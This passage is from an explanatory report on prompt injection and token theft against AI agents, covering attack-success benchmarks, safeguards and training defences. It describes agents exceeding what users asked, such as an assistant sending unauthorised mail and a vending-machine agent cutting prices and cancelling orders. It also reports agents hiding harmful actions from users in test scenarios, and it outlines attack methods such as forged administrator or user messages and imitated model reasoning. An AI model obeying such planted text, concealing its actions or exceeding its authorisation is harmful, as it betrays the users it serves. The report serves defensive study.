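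Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The number that lost data is probably between the two, because some of the exposed companies lost nothing and others didn't announce their losses.

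This was ordinary credential theft, made worse by broad permissions. The intruders used valid tokens, so they did not have to deceive the chatbot or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. One supplier held tokens for hundreds of companies, and those tokens gave access to far more than conversations with website visitors. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Chu proves more generally that a safeguard in one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another.

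### Token theft in 2026

Context.ai, a start-up, had a similar breach in March 2026. It had offered an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could act in users' other applications, and it stored the access tokens they needed to do so. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), an intruder entered its cloud environment, probably took some users' tokens, and appears to have used one to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company.

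Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its consumer office suite with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when it requested permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let that choice grant broad access to the company's workspace. An administrator could have required approval for such a grant.

Context.ai had discovered the intrusion in March, hired investigators, told one affected customer and shut down the environment. It did not learn until April, partly from information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. The shutdown came too late to prevent the theft, and a stolen token can remain valid until it expires or someone cancels it. Vercel later suggested that the compromise might affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More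 Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

The method also works on suppliers whose main product is not an AI agent. On 12 June 2026, Klue, which sells information about companies' competitors, found that an intruder had used its connections to reach customers' sales data, as Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*. Poireault (2026) reported in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity firms.

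SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes both the Drift and Klue thefts to the criminal group ShinyHunters, as part of a year-long campaign with up to 700 reported victims. Google had tracked the Drift intruder under a different name, so who carried out that theft is less certain than how it was done. The group first persuaded Salesforce users to authorise a malicious application, then moved on to suppliers that already held many customers' tokens. Microsoft responded with tools that help companies see which applications have access to their accounts and that flag suspicious use.

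Thieves also steal tokens to use the AI models themselves. In November 2026, Arghire reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers had been collecting credentials for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models through someone else's account. The account's owner may have to pay for the thief's use.

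## How often attacks succeed in tests

A hostile email or web page works only if the model mistakes its text for a command, which current models usually don't do, whereas a stolen token works every time until someone cancels it. Researchers measure how often these hostile messages and pages work with the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. These two shares can be very different for the same model in the same test.

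### Counting by attempt, by scenario and after several tries

A test scenario consists of a user's task, a place where the attacker can put text, and an action the attacker wants. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, all in the same scenario. The success rate is 1% per attempt but 10% per scenario, because attacks succeeded in one of the ten scenarios. The tester could also report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts, which rises as k grows.

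If every attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the others, that chance would be:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes pre-release tests of the model, gives a success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0% of the time, but Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

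The gap is wider for models that are easier to deceive. The table adds two other models from the same card and two older results. One is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the other, for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The tests differ, so only the last two columns within each row are comparable.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
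|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Attempts are not independent because scenarios differ in difficulty. If ten attempts have failed in one scenario, it is probably a hard one, so the eleventh is less likely to succeed than an average attempt. Suppose attacks succeeded on one attempt in ten in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. A single attempt would then succeed 0.2% of the time, but at least one of 15 attempts in the same scenario would succeed only 1.6% of the time.

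Attack success rates can vary widely between scenarios. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, whereas 15 successes spread at random would have fallen in about nine. A user whose work resembled that scenario would have faced a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt, while other users would have faced a rate close to zero.

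### The Gray Swan competition

The test behind the 2.0% figure grew out of a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that called tools such as email, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that worked through a screen.

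Every model tested was vulnerable to some attacks. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an automated judge scored the answer for concealment and sometimes for other forms of deception. In one scenario, which closely resembles the inbox example, a user asks for a summary of urgent mail, and text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

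This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the check on its answer. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the attempts with harmful action passed. Concealment matters if the user can still undo the damage, such as when the agent has hidden an email. If the agent has already sent a private file to a stranger, an honest summary comes too late, so the rate of harmful action is the relevant figure.

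The counting method also lowered the success rates. Participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attempt for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submitted attempts but 3.2% of all attempts.

However, the competitors knew much more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had used. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally has to guess all of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were in a single exchange. They did not test attacks that develop over several exchanges. They also turned off "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for most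 models. The one model they tested both ways resisted attacks somewhat better with thinking on.

Although the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was low, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For each model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that competitors were running out of ideas.

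Attacks that succeeded against one model often worked on others. When the researchers took the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds a way past one well-defended agent may therefore be able to compromise several others with little extra effort.

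More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the relationship between capability and resistance to attacks was too weak to distinguish from chance. How the developer trained the model seems to have mattered more.

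### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its models. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with thinking on, from its system card. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that learns from its results. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
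|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack must get past both.

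The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* pointed out that the zero for browsers held only with auto mode on. The safeguards made an even bigger difference to the older Opus 4.8, whose rate fell from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%. But safeguards vary in quality. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

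The true success rate can also be above zero even when no attack succeeds in a test. If an attacker could break 2.3% of all scenarios like these, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable scenarios about one time in twenty. This calculation applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

Anthropic soon tested Opus 5 again for the system card of Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had expanded its collection from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios to 1,804 attacks in 37. Anthropic reported that the new attacks succeeded against Opus 5 0.4% of the time on one attempt and 4.8% within 15 attempts, about double the earlier figures. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 0.1% and 1.0%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, with a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

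Fable 5.1 looks far less secure in the coding test with Shade, where the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 of 40 scenarios. With probes, those figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. On Gray Swan's fixed collection, only 0.3% of attacks on the same model in coding tasks succeeded within 15 attempts. A company could truthfully quote either result to describe how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection while coding.

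Opus 5 also did worse when the coding test was repeated. The attack success rate was 2.68% instead of 0.56%, and attacks succeeded in 27 scenarios instead of 13. One possible reason is that the later tests included a feature of the finished product that has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer when a filter for dangerous cyber or biological requests is triggered. In the first coding test, attacks had succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 5. On the fixed collection, however, Anthropic found that these substitutions did not make Fable 5.1 easier to attack.

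Shade is harder to defend against than a fixed list of attacks, but it was not fully adaptive in the coding test. An adaptive attacker revises its attacks in response to the defence it faces. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker who could keep practising on the new model might do better. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have a harder time than Shade, because they don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts may expose them.

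Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. However, the company found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as when users paste text containing them into the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers should handle.

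This weakness fits how models assign authority. A pasted email is labelled as the user's own words, so a model trained to be wary of instructions in tool results may still follow instructions in the email. Someone who pastes a suspicious message into a chat to ask whether it is safe could get less protection than someone whose agent fetches the same message from the mailbox.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, tested newer models from several companies. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacks' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

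| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

These are 7 of the 22 models on the list. Across the 21 in the original test, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The margins of error are wide because each model faced few test cases, about 200 judging by the size of the margins. The results are precise enough to distinguish Gemini 4 Carbon from Fable 5.2, but not to show that Carbon is safer than Argon or that GPT-6 Astra is safer than Fable 5.2.

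The choice of attacks has a large effect on the rates. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time in PromptArmor's test, compared with 0.4% for a single attempt in Gray Swan's enlarged collection. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 33.3% in PromptArmor's test and 3.1% for a single attempt in Gray Swan's smaller collection. The rankings also differ, with Anthropic's models ahead of all their rivals in Gray Swan's test and Google's new models ahead in PromptArmor's.

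PromptArmor sells security services to companies that use AI, so it profits if they consider models unsafe. It also advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other tests. But the company has a record of finding real flaws, including the leaks in Claude Cowork and Google's Antigravity, and a test built to find failures can help show what a determined attacker might achieve. Its percentages are less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed in everyday use, where most hostile text is probably cruder.

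The choice of attacks can't fully explain the large differences between models, because all of them faced the same test and Grok 4.5 failed about nine times as often as Fable 5.2. Newer versions are usually safer, but not always. xAI's Grok 4.7 improved to 33.3%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 31.4%, did worse than the earlier Kimi K3. Switching an agent to a cheaper or newer model may therefore change its security a great deal, even if its permissions stay the same.

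### Auto mode: zero in one test, most attempts in another

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode in Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quoted. Auto mode became Claude Code's default in mid-August. Thariq, who promoted the announcement on Twitter, wrote that it should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", and Willison replied that he would love to believe it.

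Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that led the agent to run his code on the user's machine. He said it worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) reported the attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* and considers Rehberger one of the most credible researchers working on prompt injection. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, gives a range of roughly 60 to 80% and notes that the sample was small. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

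Heaton argues that both numbers can be correct. Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against attacks written in advance. Rehberger studied the defence and then designed an attack against it in which each step the agent took looked reasonable on its own. A prepared set of attacks is unlikely to include that sequence.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 0.00% is an average over many different attacks, while the 60 to 80% is the success rate of one attack after its inventor had made it work. The latter leaves out any earlier ideas that failed, so it doesn't show that most attacks on auto mode succeed. But a criminal needs only one attack that works and can then reuse it, so the 60 to 80% is a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do to a particular user.

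Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who adjusted their methods easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. This is one reason Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition with new scenarios and newer models instead of relying on a permanent list.

Anthropic did not treat Rehberger's finding as a flaw it had to fix. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports the company's reply that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that users should rely on isolating the agent and controlling its network access. That is a sensible description of what a classifier can do, but it is hard to reconcile with talk of defeating the trifecta. Users who never changed the default setting may have heard only that more confident claim.

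### Low rates and large numbers of users

Even a 0.2% success rate per hostile email adds up when an agent reads many emails. If a user's assistant received one hostile message a week, each with an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 10%.

Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks on a popular service. About 2.5 million people used Meta's Muse on a given day in October. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the agents on a service that size reads a hostile message each day, making 2,500 attempts. At a 0.2% success rate, five would succeed each day, or about 1,800 a year. At 7.6%, PromptArmor's figure for the model on which OpenAI launched Dots, 190 would succeed each day. PromptArmor's attacks are probably much better than the average hostile email, so the second total illustrates the risk from skilled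 attackers rather than the number to expect. Dziemian and colleagues also argue that low rates matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

These totals treat attacks as independent, but users of the same service share the same model and safeguards. If a message works against one person's agent, it will probably work against many others. Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 card that an attacker does not have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. The invoice fraud that Microsoft found in August involved more than a million emails. If 1% of a million recipients used the same agent, a message with a 0.2% chance of success would work against about 20 of those 10,000 agents. A message as effective as Rehberger's attack would work against at least 6,000.

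Attackers can also look for such a message before they send it. They don't know what is in a stranger's mailbox, but they can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account. The provider may notice the practice, and once it recognises a hostile message, it can block that message for every user. By then, some agents may already have sent files or made payments.

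## Training models to resist, and whether training can be enough

A provider that blocks a hostile message after it has worked protects only the users whose agents have not yet read it. A model that ignored the message the first time would protect everyone, so developers put much effort into training. They teach models to rank their sources of instruction and have them practise against attacks. Many also add a classifier, a separate program that screens text for signs of an attack.

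### Teaching a model whom to obey

A model follows a ranking of instructions like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec only if it has been trained to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught such a ranking to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, whoever wrote it.

To teach the model to accept harmless instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of authority. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. To teach it to ignore hostile instructions, they trained it to give the same answer it would have given without them. They used a second model to write hostile text for web pages and rewarded it whenever the text confused the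 model being trained.

This training improved resistance by up to 63% on the researchers' tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the model's instructions, without any training, worked far less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

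Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote the ranking as a rule. The sources, from most to least trusted, are the system message, the developer, the user and the tools. Let C(i) be the set of responses that source i allows, and B(i) the set still open to the model after it has considered the first i sources. Then:

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if at least one response is in both sets

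B(i) = B(i−1), otherwise

The model therefore follows a less trusted source only where it can do so without disobeying a more trusted one. Taken literally, this rule would not protect the inbox assistant. A user who asks for a summary hasn't forbidden the assistant to send a file, so a stranger's request for the file doesn't conflict with the user's instructions. The 2024 training avoided this problem by teaching the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. That is safer, but it also rules out the outside instructions that users want an agent to follow.

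OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists several ways such training can go wrong. A model may fail a test because the task was too hard, even though it understood the ranking of instructions. If the grader is another model, it can make mistakes. The model being trained can also score well by refusing everything.

Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message for each task, tested it on the model in training and revised it. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

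Training raised the average resistance of a small version of GPT-5 from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks, resistance rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so they still succeeded about one time in eight. Users' preference scores for the model's answers fell slightly.

The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more weight to text that software has labelled as privileged. This increases the harm from a labelling mistake like OpenClaw's, which put the names of shared contacts straight into the prompt. Even correct labels can fail, because models partly infer the speaker from the style of the text. Ye and colleagues exploited this with text that imitated a model's own private reasoning. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, but the same requests almost never succeeded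 without the imitation.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, concludes that ranking reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it. It adds that researchers had mostly tested ranking on models alone, not on working agents.

### Twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke

A classifier can be added without changing the main model. It reads and scores incoming text or the model's output, and the surrounding software blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary mail.

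In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested four such classifiers and eight other published defences, some against prompt injection and some against attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers' paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), argued that those rates came from testing against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. The new tests instead let attackers study each defence and revise their attacks after seeing the results. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a reward) and a competition with more than 500 people.

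The table shows their results for defences against prompt injection. The attacker could keep trying, so the rates are not comparable with those for a single attempt.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
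| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. Human competitors did even better than the automated search. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them.

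The attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing someone would lack. For example, the search against the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, so they did not limit the attacker's computing power. Their results don't show how often ordinary criminals would succeed, and the researchers still considered classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's more recent safeguards also reduced attackers' success rates considerably in its own tests.

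They also drew a lesson from image recognition, where researchers had spent a decade on similar attacks. Training against a fixed set of attacks fails as soon as the attacker changes method. Only training in which the attacks improve along with the model has produced meaningful resistance, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI had already begun to train this way. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacking model that could test a draft attack in a simulator and read the browser agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email in the inbox made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks this model found.

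GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of this idea. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call it the largest documented safety training run.

Each round of training starts with an ordinary task for a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining simulated private data. The attacker may change only what an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of one email or a single search result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the draft. Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker receives no reward for it.

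The defender then does its task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. The researchers use the results of each round to update both models, so each faces a stronger opponent later. When they used only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so they gave it many different defenders to beat.

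OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by recreating scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Repeated testing explains part of the difference. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

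GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

OpenAI then used attacks written by GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure covers only direct injections, so it does not measure the risk from a stranger's email.

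The results for indirect injection were less impressive. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in harder tests, which used some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task, including coding with an agent, that the researchers had kept out of the training. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the model clearly resisted familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones. PromptArmor's attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol far more often than would be expected from OpenAI's own figures.

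Wallace and colleagues list three areas where GPT-Red has had less training: images and other non-text media, attacks that develop over several exchanges, and attempts to get forbidden content from a model. Its training goals for indirect attacks, such as stealing data or deleting files, also involve actions that a program can check. An attack that slants a summary is harder to grade, but it may be enough to commit fraud.

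### Contextual integrity

All of this training assumes that the model has a wrong instruction to recognise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that this assumption would hold less often as agents took on more complicated work. Their example is the email claiming that the head of department has approved a travel refund. It contains no hidden command, and an agent that handles refunds is supposed to pay if the approval is real.

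They analyse the problem with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, information isn't simply private or public. Whether someone may pass it on depends on the norms of the setting, which the theory describes with five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these from sharing information to taking action:

| Parameter | What the agent must establish | In the refund case |
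|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The traveller, or someone posing as the traveller |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The owner of the account that receives the money |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The traveller and the department that pays |
| Information type | What data or action the request involves | A payment for travel costs |
| Transmission principle | What makes the action permissible | Approval by the head of department |

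An attacker can succeed by getting the agent to accept a false value for one of these parameters. A forged message from an administrator, like the one that fooled the vending machine, gives a false sender, and a made-up approval gives a false transmission principle. Even if the agent gets all five parameters right, an attacker can still argue that the action would be reasonable, for example because an important client will leave if nobody replies.

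### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause: one claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine.

They first tested whether two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could distinguish the versions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59. Neither was designed to detect false claims of permission, and neither was given the user's request, so the result is better evidence of the limits of screening an email by itself than of how well these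 products detect hidden commands.

The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. It ran on either Meta's Llama 3.3 or SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. The user had asked for either replies or a summary. When asked for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. The table shows how often it sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claiming permission | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, email claiming permission |
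|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised mail than the model it was based on. The false claim raised the rate by only three or four percentage points for either model. In most cases, the assistant had simply gone beyond what the user asked for. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler kind of threat, but they did not establish the cause.

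SecAlign was also worse than Llama at warning users. The researchers tested both models on 4,300 human-written injections and asked them to report suspicious emails. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A model can therefore learn to ignore planted commands without getting better at telling the user about them.

An assistant running on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted the original emails much better, sending unauthorised mail in only 0.67% of 150 scenarios. The researchers then had another copy of the same model rewrite the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. Emails written to deceive Claude also worked without changes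 on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

The 96.7% figure is for repeated attempts by an attacker that knew the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to send email when appropriate without asking the user first. An attack counted as successful as soon as the assistant sent any email, even a harmless confirmation, so the figure doesn't measure data theft. But the attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, so persistence alone doesn't easily explain the result.

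### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no agent can avoid this problem entirely if it has only the content in front of it to go on. Consider two situations. In one, the head of department has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval. Suppose everything the agent can observe is the same in both, including its memory and the results of any checks, and call this observation o. The agent must then act with the same probability, p, in both situations:

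P(pays the attacker) + P(blocks the honest request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same decision for the same observation is certain to make one of them. More training can change p, but it can't give the agent different values of p for situations that look identical.

The proof is correct but shows less than the paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, might suggest. An agent that never pays based on an email has p = 0 and never falls for this attack, but it delays honest requests. The proof also does not establish how often an agent encounters two situations it cannot distinguish, so attack success rates could still be very low.

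Whether an agent should risk paying a false claim or delaying an honest one depends on what each error costs. Suppose one approval claim in 1,000 is false, and delaying an honest request costs $5 in staff time. Paying at once is cheaper on average only if a false payment would lose less than about $5,000 (0.999 × $5 / 0.001 = $4,995). The agent could reasonably pay for a $300 train ticket but should hold back payment of the $88,000 invoice from the fraud of 22 October. Attackers could respond by sending more small claims, which would raise the share that are false and lower the sensible limit.

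### Checking a claim at its source

The argument no longer applies if the agent can look up the approval. It can then tell a genuine request from a forged one, because only the genuine one will have an entry in the department's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept in an appendix that the ambiguity disappears if the agent has a trusted and accurate way to check whether an action is appropriate. Companies already protect human employees this way, for example by phoning a supplier before changing its bank details.

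An agent checking an emailed payment request has to use a source that the attacker does not control. Judging whether the email sounds genuine gives the agent no new information, and following a link in the email to confirm an approval may lead back to the attacker. Ordinary software should also hold the payment until the answer arrives, because the email might persuade the model to skip the check. Varonis's test agent had instructions to verify senders but still sent out credentials.

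*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter version for agents that deal with one another. An agent that makes a claim about private data, such as that a value is below a limit, must prove it mathematically without revealing the data. Software checks the proof with a fixed calculation that no wording can influence. A deceived agent could still write a false sentence, but it could not produce a valid proof of it. But the proof shows only that the claim is true of the data used to make it. If a criminal has entered a false approval in the records, the proof will be valid even though the payment is fraudulent.

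Many claims cannot be checked against a record. An agent may be able to confirm who sent a message or whether a manager approved a payment, but it cannot look up whether a client is really about to leave. The shop that steered an agent's advice towards its own product did not need to make a false claim. Asking the user can settle some of these cases, but users often approve requests too readily, as the developers in Anthropic's test did.

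Checking a claim at its source therefore works best for payments, access to accounts and the release of sensitive files, where organisations often keep records and mistakes are serious. It helps much less with everyday judgements about what is urgent, relevant or worth recommending. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That is plausible, but they do not measure how common these claims are now.

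### What the falling success rates can show

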